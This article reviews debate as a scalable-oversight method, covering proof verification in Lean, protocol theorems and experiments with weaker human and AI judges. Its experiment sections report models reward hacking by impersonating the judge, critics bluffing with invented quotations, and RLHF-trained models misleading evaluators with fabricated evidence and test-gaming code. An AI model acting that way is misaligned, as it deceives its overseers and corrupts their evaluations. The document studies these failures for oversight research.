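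## Debate rules meant to cancel a computational advantage

A judge who can't find the mistakes in an argument could accept only arguments that a computer can check. Mathematicians can already do this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude's help. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. A day after its release, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

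They did this without understanding it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language and that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long.

### What a proof checker can settle

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a computer running 64 threads at once. A listener who runs such a check doesn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, or follow any step of the proof. The checker rejects the proof if any step fails, so an error can't go undetected among the millions of lines.

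She still has to know what statement the proof proves. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake could turn a hard claim into an easy one, which a persuader could then prove.

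Such gaps are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and according to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the main theorem of the paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its Lean statement is two lines long and uses definitions that experts had vetted. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of a much longer statement, the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

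The checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's core checker and others in 2026, as AI models became good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen one do this unless someone asked it to. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof, based on set theory, that it never accepts a false statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof with it and several independent checkers.

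With these precautions, a listener can be almost certain that a theorem is true. But she can't learn from the check why the persuader chose to prove that theorem and not another. A persuader who trolls a mathematician by proving "x implies t" could attach a Lean proof to every theorem, and the mathematician's belief in x would fall just as far. Most of the claims people need help with, such as whether a drug works or a contract is fair, also can't be written in Lean.

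### Writing out the whole argument

For claims that depend on human judgment, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a set of rules called doubly-efficient debate. Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what the judge would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

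For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomized trials that ran for at least six weeks, and combine their results. Alice follows these instructions and records a verdict on every study. If Bob says she was wrong to keep a study, the judge reads only that study.

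Under these rules, the judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the work is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the work takes, even if the liar has unlimited computation.

Obfuscated arguments don't work here. Every step is small enough for the judge to check, so Bob can check them all and find the wrong one. A liar who wanted to show that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, of which there are more than 10³⁰⁰.

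Honest debaters also have to write everything out, which can take far too much computation. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 10,000 steps, but each step relies on a shortcut that would take 10,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has 100 million steps. Justifying a shortcut that an AI system learned from its training data might take an argument about as long as the data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI programmer, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

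If Alice writes only her 10,000 steps and then expands whichever one Bob challenges, the debate takes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million, but obfuscated arguments become possible again. If Alice fills her 10,000 steps with claims that neither debater can assess, and one of them is false, Bob doesn't know which to challenge. To find out, he would have to expand them all, which takes 100 million steps.

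### Planting a problem with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the debate about RSA-2048, the liar claims that there is no factor in one range after another, without any way of knowing. Bob could respond like this:

1. He picks two large primes of his own and multiplies them.
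2. He shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, and asks whether it has a factor in a certain range.
3. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can make this question the subject of the debate. He wins, because he knows the factors.
4. If the copy answers correctly, he has to challenge a step in Alice's original argument.

The primes are a trapdoor, a secret that makes a problem easy for the person who planted it. This works only if Bob can create problems with trapdoors and Alice cannot tell them from the problems that come up in real debates.

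For some problems, Bob can't create a trapdoor. One example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. The function is easy to compute, but there is no known practical way to find an input that produces a particular output. The puzzle is to take a random string x and find a string w such that hashing the two together gives all zeros. To plant a solved puzzle, Bob would need an x and a w that work, and finding even one such pair is infeasible.

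Giving each puzzle its own random target, instead of all zeros, fixes this. Bob can then choose x and w first, hash them, and use the result as the target. Alice can't tell this target from a random one. Trapdoors therefore seem to require some freedom to choose what a solution has to achieve.

One way to guarantee that freedom is to assume that every question is as likely to come up as its opposite. Bob could then pick a candidate solution at random and ask whichever of the two questions it solves. But debaters would have to be able to answer both questions, and the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a road network has a route of at most 100 miles between two towns, but there is no known fast way to check whether it has a route longer than 100 miles that never visits the same place twice.

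A reader raised the more basic objection that the fresh copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". The reply was that this should count against her if the planted question is about as hard as the ones she claims to have answered, but that nobody knew how to define "about as hard" usefully. The trapdoor rules remain unproven.

### Making Alice say where Bob is wrong

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate goes roughly as follows:

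1. Alice states her answer. Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities settles whether the original claim counts as true in this round, and Alice wins or loses points.
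5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it. After the last split, the judge decides a single small claim directly.

Alice's points in each round are:

stake × direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Until the last round, the formula compares Bob's new probabilities with his old ones. In the last round, when the stake is highest, it compares his probabilities with the judge's decision.

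Suppose Alice is lying and has split her claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob had to challenge one, as in earlier debates, he would pick a true one nine times out of ten. Here he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He thereby gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance, which matches his view that Alice is lying.

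Alice now has to choose a subclaim and say which way Bob is wrong about it. If the judge decides that subclaim at a stake of 1, she scores:

| What Alice says about the 90% | Subclaim is true (9 in 10) | Subclaim is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

So Alice gains nothing on average, because the better she hides her mistake, the less wrong Bob's probabilities are. With q subclaims, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and he is usually wrong by only that much. If Alice hides the mistake again in a second split, his usual error falls to 1/q².

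Bob has to consider combinations of subclaims, because assigning each one a separate probability could let Alice score points against him. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent and gave each a 90% chance of being true, he would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, which contradicts his claim that she is lying.

Alice would also score if she secretly knew which subclaim was false. She could pick one of the others, say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. The proof deals with this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy when he sets his probabilities, so that he can use anything she can work out. In practice, the two debaters should therefore be copies of the same model or very similar ones. In an online discussion of the protocol, someone who asked about this was told that a stronger Alice could probably make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The rules can therefore protect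 a weak judge from a strong persuader only if the judge can find an equally strong estimator.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Suppose instead that Alice is honest, and that her main claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. Bob can still insist that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on the probability of each subclaim, so Alice gains just 0.1 when the judge decides one. If she has to split each subclaim into ten again, Bob needs to be only one percentage point off. After six splits, her gain is 0.000001, which in practice nobody could distinguish from the zero that a liar gets.

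The protocol therefore needs arguments that remain reliable despite small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ, where lower is better. Suppose someone's answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and these errors can be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε.

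In one example, the debate is about whether most studies of a drug show that it works, when two-thirds of them do. If there are six studies, four are favourable. To deny that most are favourable, Bob has to say that at least one of the four is mistaken, which would leave a tie. He keeps his doubt about each study as small as possible by giving each of the four a 25% chance of being the mistaken one. An error of 25 percentage points on each of these studies leads to an error of 100 points on the main claim, so the argument has a stability of 4.

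An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a stability of 10. The genealogist's line of descent has 100 parent-child links, so its stability is 100 if the client checks them all in one round. Bob could then deny the whole line while being off by only one percentage point on each link.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many uncertain claims. This is reasonable when the claims are rough human judgments, but less so for a mathematical proof, in which every step has to hold. They suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using their protocol for the rest. A long chain of reasoning in physics or law may fit neither method, because it can depend on every step without being formal enough for Lean.

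### What the theorem guarantees

A procedure is complete if honest claims can win and sound if false claims can't. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers both, for a debate with d splits:

- **Completeness:** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she might raise, and her argument is ρ-stable. She can then expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, however much computation Bob has. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds on all but 2γ of them.
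- **Soundness:** For any strategy Alice might use, there is a reply by Bob that keeps her average score to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

With three splits and a stability of 4, an honest Alice expects at least 1/256 of a point. If she gives the right answer only half the time, Bob can limit her expected score to 1/512 plus the margin. The difference is small, but it rewards her for being right. Developers could also use her average score to tell whether training had worked, since a low score would mean she was either wrong too often or relying on arguments the protocol can't accept.

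Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs toward rejection when stability fails. It rejects true claims for which Alice has only an unstable argument, because it can't distinguish them from false claims with the same kind of argument. She needs to find only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist.

Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), multiplied by the length of the question, by d² and by 1/η². It is exponential in q because q subclaims have 2^q combinations of true and false, and Bob needs a probability for each. The factor q × 2^(3q) is about 1.6 million for six subclaims, 11 billion for ten and 2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty. Alice therefore has to split her claims into a few parts at a time, and a review of 600 studies would need several rounds. These figures are for the method in the proof, and a trained model might need far less computation.

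The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy. The proof builds it by starting with equal probabilities for every combination and correcting them each time Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the right answers at every step. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds him.

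A second theorem says that if training succeeds, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Success here means that she has found nearly the best strategy available to her, given that Bob will respond almost as well as he can. The theorem assumes that the share of questions on which she can't answer her own subclaims is at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and that the share with unstable arguments is also within this limit. With three splits (d = 3) and a stability of 4 (ρ = 4), guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each kind of failure to occur on at most one question in 25,600.

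An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now coauthors, found and fixed it. The corrected definition limits the error in each subclaim's probability taken on its own, whereas the original used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given how others turn out.

Bob gives each of the ten true subclaims a 90% probability, so he is only 10 points off on each, and Alice can challenge him only on those separate probabilities. But once nine have turned out true, he is certain that the tenth is false, so he is 100 points off on that conditional probability. A definition of stability that considers only small conditional errors would count an argument as stable even though Bob could use this trick against it.

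### Whether this solves the original problem

When the team announced the first version on a forum in 2025, one reader was impressed by the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Someone asked why, and suggested that many people might be reassured to learn that such arguments threaten only completeness. The reader answered that the threat to completeness had always been the problem. The hard part is accepting long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and the reader didn't think the protocol did this for Barnes and Christiano's examples.

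The reader seems to be right about those examples. Prover-estimator debate would probably reject even the honest physics arguments among them, because they were long and fragile. The protocol adds a precise account of which arguments a judge can accept, and a proof that Bob can refute the others without vastly more computation than Alice, as long as each split has few parts.

How useful this is depends on how often people can find stable arguments for the things they want to know. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but the judge may not be able to tell whether they are independent. One respondent proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the debaters would have to argue about which proof was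 more natural. The respondent conceded that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

Another reader asked what would happen if judges had a consistent bias, such as rating gloomy claims as improbable. Alice could choose subclaims that triggered the bias, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work.

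### How little the judge has to read

The judge's time is a separate constraint. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They describe the computation behind an answer as a circuit of gates, each of which works out one bit from two others:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
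2. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, its value and the values of its inputs.

If the circuit has a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. If the judge would need a long calculation to reach a verdict, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to a mistake in it. In this way, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE while the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

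The paper puts the number of bits a judge must read at around 20 for an input of a million bits. This is the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the input, and some problems may need more. For example, if the judge's calculation takes n³ gates for an input of n bits, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very little. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most a few bits.

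These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computation, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong and obfuscated arguments can't arise. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computation were limited. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. The judge in the caffeine debate may need an afternoon to decide whether a study is flawed, even though the answer is only one bit.

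Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) find that a debater can often win in several ways that convey different things about matters outside the question, and can choose among them to serve its own purposes. They conclude that researchers should evaluate what a debate conveys to the judge as well as whether the verdict is right.

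## Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Since 2023, researchers have run debates in front of human and AI judges to test whether debate helps the judges reach the right answer more often. These experiments use two designs. In some, the debaters can read a text that the judge never sees, so they have private information. In others, the judge sees the whole problem but is worse at solving it, so the debaters have a computational advantage.

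### Hidden texts and full views

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue over questions about science fiction stories. The judge had not read the story and saw only the passages that the debaters chose to quote, which made up about 3.5% of the text on average. Judges picked the right one of two answers 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by coin toss.

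The opponent seems to have helped mainly by supplying missing facts. Advisers who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes under consultancy, a dishonest adviser had withheld key evidence that an opponent could have quoted. Michael and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to differences in reasoning skill.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both designs, with language models in every role. In three tasks the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, including mathematics and logic, everyone saw the same question. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. The table compares their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answered alone:

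| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Everyone sees the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate therefore helped much less when the judge wasn't missing a text. Even in the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when the researchers gave it the article.

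Debate did beat consultancy in every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer. A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, even if she could have scored 80% alone. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the adviser defended an answer it had chosen itself, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges were much better at noticing that the stronger model had chosen wrongly, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

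Some of the tasks without an article still involved private information, because one model's training data may have included a fact that another's did not. The mathematics, logic and programming tasks come closer to testing a purely computational advantage.

### Judging an answer in full view

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported larger gains on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A copy of the same model, the critic, then decided whether to agree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic, so the proposer still defended its own answer rather than one the researchers had assigned.

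They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and scored the judges out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. These were the gains from adding the critic:

| Task | Debaters (share they solve alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
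| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The two smallest changes were not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points.

The judge's own skill at solving the problems didn't explain where debate helped. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and its presence seems to have made the judge less likely to check solutions itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. Neither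 condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

One critique was enough. Removing the later replies made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Both tasks suit a critic unusually well, because one failing input proves a program wrong, and one example that doesn't fit can refute a proposed rule for a puzzle. A critic facing an obfuscated argument has nothing this short to show the judge. The debaters also were not told to lie, so the results show more about catching honest mistakes than about resisting manipulation.

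### Training the debaters

A persuader trained on a judge's verdicts has many chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether an opponent would prevent this (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of learning the task.

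The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It received each problem and proposed solution, plus a critique in the debate version. The same model learned to write both solutions and critiques, and its reward for a critique was higher when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

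| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held steady after the peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as training went on, even as the judge gave higher and higher scores. That stability would be valuable in subjects where nobody has the correct answers and so nobody can tell when to stop training.

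The model trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge by inserting comments that looked like part of the evaluation. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Critics learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials, they wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debaters will learn to hack the judge by default without some such restriction. Instructions to be honest made little difference. Critics told to confirm correct solutions often did so at first but rarely did by the end, since conceding lost them points.

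The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics began bluffing, routinely inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised the model's accuracy considerably, nearly to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to reward critics for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. These critics improved slowly, although others trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. A weak judge can therefore benefit little from an honest and capable adviser, because the adviser has difficulty conveying the truth.

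A similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions again became more accurate, but the critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model had almost mastered its easier problems before training began, and suspect that this led Wells and others to handicap it by limiting its reasoning.

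### People as judges

Two experiments from October 2026 used human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't seen. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent any.

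In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. The side using the trick had the true answer in some debates but not in others. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

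The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical use of these tricks might have less effect. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show that a debater would discover them in training. In a related paper, *Lying with Truths* (2026), Hu and colleagues reported that true fragments alone can mislead readers.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. This suggests a strong preference for the first speaker, though differences between the stories could explain some of the gap, since there were only four and each always used the same speaking order. Overall, participants did little better than chance. Of the 30% who correctly identified which side had used a trick, 48% sided with that side, compared with 63% of the others.

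The second October experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had a more hopeful result for people. In it, 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They chose between a true and a false statement, read either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a conversation with a single adviser, and then chose again. Some also discussed the question in groups.

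| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who read a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The debaters had no hidden text, but they had read far more about these technologies than the judges. Nobody can calculate, for example, whether a plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. By the test for private information, this experiment therefore mostly resembles the hidden-text studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also belongs with those studies. It reports that human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

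The gain in the 2026 experiment may be partly luck. The debate group started below chance and ten points behind the consultancy group, so its score might have risen somewhat even if the debates had not helped. The two groups finished about nine points apart.

AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

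Adding more judges helped human judges but not AI judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave confident voters more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups of AI judges did not benefit significantly from voting. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

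### Why the results differ

AI judges in the May experiment often gained a lot from debate, while most of those in the October experiment gained nothing. One likely reason is that the debaters had more to add in the May experiment, where a critic could find a bug that the judge had missed and point to it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, since several scored around 85% before reading the debate.

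The October rules also assigned each debater a statement to defend, so one of them always argued for a falsehood. The May rules let critics agree with a correct solution, so the judge heard a false argument only when a model had made a mistake. This difference could also help explain why the May gains were larger than those in the 2024 experiments, which also assigned answers. The 2024 figures for full-view tasks also compare debate with the judge answering alone, while the May figures compare it with a judge who has heard a one-sided defence. Such a defence can make a judge worse, so some of the May improvement may be protection from harm that the adviser caused.

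Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. This fits their AI judges, since Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters and Gemma too weak to follow them. It fits the human judges less well, because they presumably knew least about the technologies and still improved.

The two experiments with human judges are compatible, because a debate can improve people's judgment on average and still leave them open to rhetorical tricks. Liu and colleagues didn't ask participants for a verdict before the debate or compare debate with a single adviser, so we can't tell from their results whether debate helped. The innocent suspects in their cases were also those whom earlier readers of the stories had most often thought guilty, which made the cases hard.

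More rounds of argument had no clear effect in the 2024 or May experiments, but letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge in August. Training may explain the difference. Critics that had learned to bluff raised objections worth correcting, while an untrained critic's first objection was usually all the judge needed.

### Misleading arguments that nobody asked for

Developers commonly train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In theory, this rewards a model for convincing people whether or not it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show that models learn to mislead people under ordinary training, without any instruction to deceive.

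The study's 35 evaluators for reading questions could see the passage but had only three minutes to judge an answer, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. Another ten evaluators, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups could see everything relevant but lacked time, so the other party's advantage was close to purely computational.

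Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, the trained models quoted selectively, invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. One such program passed every test its evaluators tried but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests.

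Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the figures in the table are weak evidence of how often ordinary training leads them to do so.

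The August experiment provides better evidence that misleading behaviour can appear without anyone asking for it. The model learned to impersonate the judge without being told to, because the judge rewarded it for doing so. However, it fooled another AI model, and people might have noticed the trick.

### Effects of a growing gap

None of these experiments measured how a judge's error grows with the persuader's computational advantage when both see all the facts. Elasky and colleagues could not separate the critic's advantage over the judge from other differences between their models and tasks. Carro and colleagues did not directly vary the size of the advantage. The August experiment weakened the judge, but only to one lower level.

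The closest attempt is a 2025 study by Engels and others of four games, including debate and the party game Mafia. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, weaker overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger, but at a given gap in skill they succeeded most often in debate. Some Mafia players know roles that others don't, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a computational advantage.

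A direct test would keep the judge and the problems the same, show everyone the same facts, and give the persuader one, ten or a hundred times as much computation. It would need problems with known answers, some of which have no short refutation, and persuaders trained to win. The untrained models in most of these studies may have missed the best dishonest strategies, and none of the studies tested whether trained debaters learn to build obfuscated arguments that defeat an equally capable opponent.

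It is also still unknown how well people would judge a debate about a problem they can see in full when both debaters reason far better than they do. Whenever people judged debates in these studies, the debaters had facts that the judges lacked, and only AI judges were used in the debates where the judge could see everything. Wen and colleagues let people see everything but included no opponent to point out mistakes.
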